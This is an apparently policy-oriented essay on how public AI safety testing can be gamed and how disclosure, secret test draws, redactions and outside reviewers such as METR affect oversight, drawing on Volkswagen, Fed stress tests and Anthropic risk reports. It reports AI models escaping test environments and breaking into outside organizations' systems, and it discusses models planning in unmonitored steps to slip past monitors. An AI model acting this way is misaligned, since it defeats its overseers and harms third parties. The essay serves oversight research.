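They also recommend partial disclosure and warn that decision-makers who benefit from secrecy are likely to exaggerate the threat of gaming, because secrecy can also hide bias or careless work. Under partial disclosure, banks and credit bureaus reveal which facts they consider but not the exact weight of each, so customers can object to an unfair factor without being able to calculate how to beat the formula.

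Part of their argument doesn't apply well to AI. They expect gaming to be rare partly because a person would have to change many habits at once, in ways that are hard to work out. An AI developer can automatically adjust billions of numbers in a model until it passes, which usually makes the second and third conditions easy to meet. The first and fourth therefore matter most. If Heron's developer publishes the threshold "meaningful help to novices", the honest way to stay below it is to make Heron give novices less help. But if an outside tester publishes the exact tasks, the developer can pass without making Heron any safer.

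### A test with 200 possible failures

A calculation shows how much a tester gains by publishing the method but keeping the cases secret. Suppose experts have listed 200 ways Heron's filters could fail, with one test case for each. The tester uses 20 of these cases, and Heron passes only if it handles all 20.

If the tester publishes the 20 cases in advance and never changes them, a developer can fix only those and be certain to pass with 180 failures unfixed.

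Now suppose the tester publishes the method but draws the 20 cases secretly and at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. If the developer has fixed a share q of the failures, each draw has probability q of picking a fixed failure, and the probability that all 20 do is q^20.

| Failures fixed | Failures left | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 100 | 100 | About 1 in a million |
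| 180 | 20 | 12% |
| 198 | 2 | 82% |
| 200 | 0 | 100% |

The secret draw works somewhat like a cipher's key. There are about 10^46 possible sequences of 20 draws, so the developer cannot prepare for a particular one. The only sure way to pass is to fix all 200 failures, which is what the tester wants. The developer can know this in advance without weakening the test.

As the fourth row shows, a developer with two failures left will probably pass, even though either failure could be dangerous. Cutting its chance of passing to 5% would take about 300 draws, so it would be simpler to run all 200 cases once. Random draws can catch widespread neglect but often miss a single dangerous gap, so a tester should check the worst known failures every time and use random draws for the rest.

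The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Every failure is equally likely to come up, and the test always detects one that the developer has not fixed.
- Fixing one failure has no effect on the others.
- The developer cannot learn the cases in advance or influence the draw.
- The list of 200 is complete.
- The developer takes the test once.

If the tester never drew the same case twice, the 12% and 82% would fall only slightly, to 11% and 81%. The assumption that fixes are independent matters more. A good fix for one failure may also fix several similar ones, so the developer that fixed the published 20 might have fewer than 180 left. Attackers also keep inventing new methods, so the list is unlikely to be complete, and a model that passes all 200 cases could still fail on others.

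### Volkswagen's defeat devices

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing defeat devices in its diesel cars. A defeat device weakens a car's pollution controls outside the official test. The test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

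The fixed schedule made the cheating easier, but a secret one might not have prevented it. The bigger problem was how much the test differed from normal driving. A car on rollers can travel for twenty minutes without anyone turning the steering wheel, whatever speeds the tester chooses.

Outsiders exposed the gap by measuring the same pollutants on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars in the United States with portable instruments on board. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted the deception only after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.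 The engineers could tell that the emissions were too high because the legal limit was public.

After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add new tests but refused to say what they would be. The European Union instead required new types of car, from September 2017, to pass a test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. The rules for the road test are public, but traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, so a carmaker cannot tune an engine to one fixed schedule.

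The European rules still leave room for gaming. They limit the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that count, so carmakers know which conditions the test will never cover. At first they also let cars emit about twice the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less accurate.

Heron's developer could similarly check whether the filters work as well on real customers' questions as they did in the test. It could publish the size of any gap without publishing the questions.

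### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Banking regulators have debated openness and gaming in more detail than anyone in AI. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs regular stress tests of whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It describes an imaginary recession, uses 21 linked models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters, and calculates how far the bank's capital, which absorbs losses, would fall. A bank with a larger projected fall must normally hold more capital, which leaves less money for shareholders.

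Suppose the models predict that a bank would lose 4% on each of two kinds of loan, but the bank's own analysts expect an 8% loss on the second kind, which pays more interest. If the bank knows the models, it can shift its lending to the second kind and earn more without having to hold extra capital. This would make the bank more fragile without raising its predicted losses.

From 2019, the Federal Reserve published the general structure of its models and their main variables, but not the full equations. This resembled the partial disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend. In December 2024, banking groups sued for fuller disclosure. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that the opaque models had volatile and sometimes unjust effects.

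In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing nearly everything about its bank stress tests. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) disclosed the models' equations, variables and coefficients, with the reasons for choosing them and the alternatives. The Federal Reserve would publish the models every year and ask for comments on each year's hypothetical recession and on any major change to the models. It expected this to increase trust, improve criticism from academics and banks, and help banks plan.

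It also acknowledged the drawbacks. Banks could more easily arrange their assets to reduce the capital they had to hold, and risks could build up where the models were weakest. If banks copied the official models, they might all miss the same danger. Having to consult the public before every major change would also delay updates to the models.

Two details of the proposal were meant to limit gaming. The Federal Reserve would examine banks' balance sheets as of September 30 instead of December 31, and would publish the year's material for comment only after that date, when it would be too late for banks to rearrange their assets for that year's test. It could also choose any date in a full year, instead of a five-month window, for the part of the test that simulates a market crash. A bank that wanted to look safe on the chosen day would have to look safe for most of the year. This resembles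 the secret draw in the 200-failure example, because the method is public but banks can't predict the sample.

Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, adjust their balance sheets to look safer and buy temporary protection that they could not maintain in a real crisis. He complained that the Federal Reserve conceded in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much capital this would remove. He also objected that the Federal Reserve had released the models, which it could not take back, before asking whether releasing them was a good idea.

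The Federal Reserve's proposal cites a precedent for Barr's worry about slow updates. From the early 2000s, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, used a stress test whose details were public. The regulator did not keep the test's assumptions up to date as the housing market changed. Both companies were still meeting the test's capital requirement weeks before the government took them over in September 2008. The test could fail this way without any gaming, but a company that knows where a test is out of date can also take advantage of it.

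While gathering comments, the Federal Reserve kept its existing models for the 2026 test and proposed leaving banks' capital buffers at their old levels. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again, arguing that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening. A one-year pause during a change of rules is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, but it meant the buffers would not reflect banks' latest risks.

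Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board approved the reforms by 6 votes to 1 on September 30, 2026. 鲍 wrote in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the final rules largely match the proposal. Banks with large trading businesses will face two simulated market crashes a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two results. It expects these changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level. Barr cast the only vote against the reforms.

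It is too early to know whether Barr is right about gaming. The best evidence would be many banks shifting into the same assets soon after the models became public, especially assets that the banks' own analysts consider riskier than the models estimate. Bank examiners can see the data needed to check for this.

An AI regulator that copied the Federal Reserve's openness would take a larger risk in one respect, because an AI developer can quickly train against a published test. A bank has to buy and sell real assets to exploit a published model, which costs money and leaves a trail.

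### How companies gamed an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popularity. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns millions of votes into a score for each model. Users make up the questions, so developers can't memorize them in advance, which should make the test hard to game.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

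Scores vary by chance, so the best of many attempts will usually overstate the model's ability. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several versions on the real site and found that companies could gain from doing this even when the versions were identical or nearly identical. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

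Meta also advertised a high score for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. It released a different version for download, which ranked far lower once users had voted on it.

Repeated attempts would similarly weaken the secret draw. A developer that has fixed 180 of the 200 failures has a 12% chance of passing once. If it can take ten tests, each with a new draw, and report only the best, its chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^10, or about 73%, though Heron would be no less dangerous. Besides keeping the questions secret, the tester must therefore limit the number of attempts or publish all of them, and make sure that the model the developer sells is the one that was tested.

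### What to publish and what to rotate

A developer can publish its criteria, its thresholds and a general description of its test methods with little risk of gaming. It should also publish how many versions of a model it tested, how many times it ran the tests, and how it chose the result it reported. These details help outsiders catch gaming without helping attackers.

The exact test items should stay secret until the test is over, and someone other than the developer should choose them if the result is to be convincing. Testers can then retire the items and publish the harmless ones, so that outsiders can judge whether the test was any good. Tasks that would teach someone to make a weapon should stay secret even after testers stop using them. To show that nobody swapped the items after seeing the results, the tester can publish a hash of the full list before the test begins.

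Replacing items makes results harder to compare. If Heron scores better than its predecessor, the new tasks may have been easier. Testers can repeat a few secret items across tests to check this, though each repetition increases the chance of a leak.

A developer should keep its detection settings secret while they are in use and change them often. It can still tell the public what kinds of misuse it looks for, and how often its filters miss a dangerous question or block a harmless one. If a published description would let an attacker get past the filters, the developer should treat that as a reason to improve the filters as well as to keep the description secret.

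Gaming often shows up as a gap between two scores that should match. Suppose Heron refuses 19 of 20 dangerous questions from an old published test but only 12 of 20 new ones that experts consider equally difficult. If Heron were equally good at refusing both sets, a gap at least this large in favor of the old questions would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The developer may have trained Heron on the old questions deliberately, or accidentally by using web data that contained them. Either way, the old score is no longer reliable.

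Results that cluster just below a threshold are another warning sign. If a company's last six models all scored between 18 and 19 points on a test where 20 triggers stronger safeguards, outsiders should ask about the runs it did not report. Unusual caution around a test date is also a warning sign, such as when a developer tightens its filters the week before an evaluation and loosens them the week after. Staff who split one large project into several small ones may be avoiding review, or the work may really have separate parts, so reviewers should read a few of the projects before accusing anyone.

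## What outside readers have found in published procedures

Supporters of openness expect outsiders to catch mistakes that a developer's staff missed. A fair test of this includes only readers who worked from public documents. It leaves out METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, because METR worked from the company's internal version.

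### Scoring the safety frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who oversees the process. The researchers published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can look up the quoted passages and contest the score.

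Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best commitments the twelve companies had already made on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this score and the median was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%.

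Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because companies used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks said only that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and left unclear who made the final decision. Heron's developer names its decision-makers, so it would do better than most on that point.

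The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. They used public material and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

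Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Others cover benchmark results, safety incidents, military work and whistleblower protection, so the overall grade is a weak measure of the quality of a company's procedures. Anthropic again came first in the frameworks domain, with a B-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but each received a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations they work under.

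The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D. The experts also chose their own weights. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's questionnaire. Another rewards them for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company that opposed the ban would lose marks no matter how carefully it tested its models.

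The index and the SaferAI study both rank Anthropic first. But the index's four indicators for frameworks have the same headings as the four parts of the study, so the two probably share blind spots, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

A framework's score measures what the company has written. The SaferAI researchers list this among their study's limitations, and add that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Heron's developer could raise its score in an afternoon by promising yearly internal audits. The promise might eventually make Heron safer, but the filters would be unchanged when the score rose.

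### Eleven months without filters

When SaferAI gave Anthropic the top score, some of the company's filters against biological weapons had been off for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* on August 14, 2026.

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms these contractors used between May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the filters, and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but their checks on many of them were too light to stop a would-be attacker from getting hired.

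A software flag meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors and other platform users had typed in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though no person read the conversations that Sonnet 5 did not mark.

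Anthropic also corrected its February risk rating, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk from its models at that time as low rather than very low, and it believes other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

The filter gap can't count as evidence that Anthropic's public policy on reporting breaches works, even though the company had updated the policy internally two months before the gap closed. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, explains how Anthropic found the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 exposed a different problem, in which a few contractors had obtained unauthorized access to several models.

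It can't count as a success for outside readers either. Someone who knew that AI companies hire contractors could have asked why the February report left contractors out, but could not have seen that a flag had turned the filters off. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes a related weakness across the industry: developers mostly evaluate biological risk in ordinary public use and pay less consistent attention to other settings, such as special access for trusted customers. A developer could make such omissions easier to spot by publishing a list of every group that uses its models and the safeguards that apply to each.

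Publishing the February verdict did help in a smaller way. It gave Anthropic something specific to correct in August, and readers can now give less weight to the next "very low" verdict. thezvi thinks Anthropic did not have to disclose failures like this one. If he is right, the public learned of the gap because the company's leaders chose to disclose it, and another developer with the same written rules might have kept quiet.

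### The rules Anthropic broke in its first year

Anthropic had admitted to smaller failures in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its own policy. Anthropic listed four departures:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy for judging how well a model works on its own, without first updating the policy.
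- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
- It did not design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was equivalent to a sixfold increase in the scale of training.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk. The three extra days matter little, and the company explained that its staff had used them to improve the tests. Anthropic began tracking gaps like the missing techniques. It changed the policy to address each of the others, and extended the deadline from three months to six.

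The changes may have been sensible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But readers could see that the company had responded to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed only because both versions of the rule were public. If the company had published only an outcome, such as "we completed our evaluations and the model is safe", readers would not have learned about the delay or the longer deadline.

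The example also shows that a published rule is of little use to outsiders without a published record of the company's testing. Anthropic did the checking itself in this case, and an outsider who knew about the three-month deadline could have caught the delay only by also knowing when the company had run each set of tests.

### A threshold that readers corrected

The clearest case of outside readers improving a procedure is a small one involving version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on February 24, 2026. One threshold in that version applied to a model that could speed up AI research enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

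Readers pointed out that the threshold could mean either that AI as a whole improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from buying more computing power. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but had no effect on the supply of chips, total progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. A model that did this would cross the threshold only under the second interpretation.

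On April 2, five weeks after publication, Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant the first reading. After another comment from readers, it also clarified that it could still pause development even when the policy did not require a pause. It did not describe either change as significantly altering the policy's substance.

The clarification made it easier to hold Anthropic to its word, but it did not make the company more cautious, because the reading it kept is the harder one for a model to reach. By August, Anthropic was reporting that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Under the old wording, the company could have waited until the answer mattered and then picked the more convenient meaning.

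The readers found the ambiguity from the exact wording alone, without test results or confidential memos. If Anthropic had published only a summary saying that it would act when AI "greatly accelerates research", they could not have found it.

### Reasons that readers could dispute

Readers can do more when a developer also publishes its reasoning. Anthropic's August report described how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. The monitors largely skip steps in which a model only writes text and doesn't use a tool, such as one for running code. thezvi objected that a model could do its planning in those steps. He proposed giving every output a small random chance of inspection, however harmless it looked, so that no activity would be certain to escape monitoring.

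He also examined Anthropic's estimate of the risk from novel biological weapons. By his account, the company put the chance that a given group would try to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon would be used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates he quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher at both ends, which would make sense if there were about ten such groups.

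He asked how many groups and attempts Anthropic had assumed, and argued that the last figure was far too low given the history of laboratory accidents. He may be wrong, but anyone can now see which number the disagreement depends on, and none of the figures would help someone build a weapon.

Outside readers could not have made either criticism from Anthropic's standing policy, which contains no such details. The verdict alone, that the risk was low, would have helped them even less. Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, should show whether either criticism had any effect.

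### Critics who needed only the outcome

Some of the most effective scrutiny in 2026 began with a company's disclosure of an incident rather than a published procedure. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests.

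Lawmakers also acted on the announcement, because the outcome alone showed them that something had gone wrong. On August 10, Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a letter in which Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and colleagues questioned Anthropic about possible negligence and complained that it had not released the logs.

In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. The lawmakers asked which models and kinds of test the company had searched, what instructions the models had received, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, because its first search had missed some of the tests.

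These are mostly questions about the review record. A fuller published procedure might have answered the question of how Anthropic searched its transcripts, but not the others.

Outcomes also gave critics a way to check Anthropic's more general claims. Part of the company's argument in the August risk report was that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. thezvi replied that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. He needed both the claim and the incident to make that argument.

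### Known gaps that stayed open

Companies are not obliged to fix the weaknesses that outside readers find in their published procedures. In a December 2025 study, SaferAI faulted companies for vague thresholds, weak independent oversight and unclear authority over decisions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides. Its experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes.

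Some companies improved. Meta, for example, rose from sixth to fourth place in the index after publishing more detail on how it identifies risks. Public criticism may have helped, but companies were also updating their frameworks because legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, and the rankings alone don't show how much each contributed.

Companies sometimes change a rule in a way critics dislike. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying the new wording better matched the threat. According to The Next Web, the August report concedes that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

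Because Anthropic publishes marked copies of most changes to its policy, readers could compare the old and new wordings of the threshold and see that its models might have crossed the old one. thezvi objected that the new threshold ignores other ways a model could help. He also argued that a company should honor a threshold even when it believes a particular crossing is harmless, since it can always think of reasons not to. The new, narrower wording was still in force in August.

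A company may accept a criticism without acting on it straight away. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare part of the August draft with internal messages and documents, and published the resulting review. The review called the draft largely faithful, but found one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and that the passage deserved more detail, but published the report without adding it.

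### Whether long reports reassure more than they inform

The August report and its accompanying material run to 186 pages. That length can make a report look thorough to people who don't read it, and can make its worst news easy to miss. Most of the press coverage led with Anthropic's higher rating for the risk of misbehaving models. The Next Web considered the filter gap, which it found in the report's fourth section, more serious.

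Social media companies face the same complaint in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish risk assessments and audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library that lets an AI assistant answer questions about the reports and cite the relevant pages. Such tools make length less of an obstacle, but they search only what a company wrote, so a reader of Anthropic's February report would have had to think to ask about contractors to find out that it left them out.

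Careful readers may also end up less reassured. thezvi found Anthropic's arguments "anti-reassuring" because he assumed they were the best the company had, and he had expected better. He became slightly less confident that the risk was low. He still thought the report was good, and said he had been wrong to be initially skeptical of such reports. He is only one reader, and an unusually persistent one, but a report written only to reassure probably would not have had this effect on him.

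A report's organization may matter more than its length. Anthropic divided its main argument about misbehaving models into eight numbered claims and added a section on limitations. This let thezvi accept some claims, reject others and identify which ones depended on each other. He rejected the seventh claim, that the company had considered enough kinds of threat, explaining that ruling out eight specific dangers shows little about a ninth.

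Few people will read that closely, so a developer should also make the bad news easy to find. Heron's developer could begin each report with a single page listing every rating it had changed since the previous report, every safeguard that had failed and every rule it had not followed, with page numbers for the details.

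## Redactions and outside reviewers with private access

Readers of a risk report can't judge the passages that the developer removed. One remedy is a private-access reviewer, an outsider who sees the full version and reports on it publicly. Anthropic has written rules for this arrangement, and METR has reviewed parts of both risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026, so there is some evidence of how it works in practice.

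### What Anthropic can remove

Anthropic's four grounds for redacting its risk reports are broad. For example, legal obligations include export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. Intellectual property includes trade secrets and the technical details of models and training methods. Public safety covers anything people could exploit to cause harm. Anthropic describes the grounds as examples, so it can also redact for other reasons.

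The grounds for redaction protect different people. Suppose a draft report on Heron contains the sentence "Heron helped novices most with step four, probably because we trained it on laboratory manuals." Removing the step protects the public, while removing the mention of laboratory manuals protects the developer from its rivals. If the developer labeled each redaction with its ground, readers would know whom it claims to protect. They would still have to trust the label, because SB 53's publication rules don't require any outsider to read the removed text.

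### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must complete a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the missing passages would matter to a reasonable outside safety researcher and someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

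The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each judge a report to be significantly redacted, so the executives can't prevent a review by deciding that the redactions are minor. Outsiders have no formal role in deciding whether a report is significantly redacted.

The condition about highly capable models leaves a larger gap. Anthropic could conclude that its models are below the threshold and redact most of the evidence for that conclusion without having to bring in a reviewer, even though outsiders would especially need one in that case. The trust could still request a reviewer, and Anthropic has promised to work toward regular public reviews of its reports.

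### Who does the review

Anthropic picks the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. It looks for people who know how tests of AI models can mislead and who have good reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

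The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report, so a critical review may come too late to affect their decision. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

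The reviewer assesses the evidence and the reasoning, explains any disagreements and recommends ways to reduce the risks. The reviewer also answers four questions about the redactions:

1. What kinds of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Are the reasons it gave in public sound?
3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
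4. Does any of the missing material bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

The fourth question may help readers most. If Heron's reviewer doubted that the filters were adequate, and wrote that the doubt came from a redacted passage, readers would know they could not settle the matter from the public version. The reviewer can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size, cost or design, but can otherwise publish any criticism, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

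### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows what a reviewer with private access can add. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. It agreed that this risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

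METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. This became the main issue in METR's review of the August report.

METR published two reviews of that report, on different sections and under different terms.

| | October 20 review | November 5 review |
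|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Automated AI research |
| What METR saw | The internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact unpublished information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | In a companion report, most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

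In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues called their work relatively lightweight. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but changed no conclusions. Because they worked only from the internal report, they could test Anthropic's reasoning but were unlikely to find facts its staff had left out. The February report, for example, had left out the contractor platforms.

For the November review, METR could compare the report with the company's own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

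The disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the overall pace of AI progress, since a model that does so can cross the threshold under the reading Anthropic adopted in April. The public version of the August report put the speedup below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

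METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

In an example from Anthropic's policy, better methods and more computing power together have the same effect in a normal year as multiplying computing power by 9. At double the pace, a year's progress would multiply it by 9^2, or 81. At 1.97 times the pace, it would multiply it by 9^1.97, or about 76. The practical difference is small, but it can determine whether a model counts as highly capable. Whether Anthropic had to commission an outside review therefore depended partly on the judgment that METR questioned.

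### Whether a public reader could have reached METR's conclusion

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post from the day after publication, said that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer show further improvement. A public reader could have suspected from this that the threshold was close, but the public statement about the factor of two suggested otherwise.

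By November, METR's own publications had made the conclusion much easier to reach. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty range was wide, at about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

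Cotra (2026) read this public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. She was also judging a later period than the August report covered, so her conclusion does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in July.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. He thought that argument no longer worked once unreleased internal models were included.

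Anthropic could have given readers most of this warning in August by publishing its central estimate and its doubts about that estimate. Rivals would have learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how to do the same. Anthropic also let METR publish a similar figure less than three months later, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic had a strong need for secrecy in August.

### Evidence that only the reviewer has seen

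The fuller access in November came with heavier redactions. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR cautioned that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

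A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify.

The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He acknowledged the commercial reasons for not publishing the material, but argued that they did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company.

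Anthropic can argue for redactions on safety as well as commercial grounds, because evidence that helps rivals build more powerful models faster could increase the danger to everyone. But a company that cared only about profits would also want to keep such evidence secret, so outsiders can't infer its motive from the redactions. Byrne's proposal would at least let a second reader judge the redactions. To limit the risk of a leak, the committee could send one technical adviser to read the report at Anthropic's office.

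### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six METR staff have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team.

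Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the October 20 review, which METR had agreed to before the announcement. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish, so readers should check the terms of each review before treating two reviews as equally independent.

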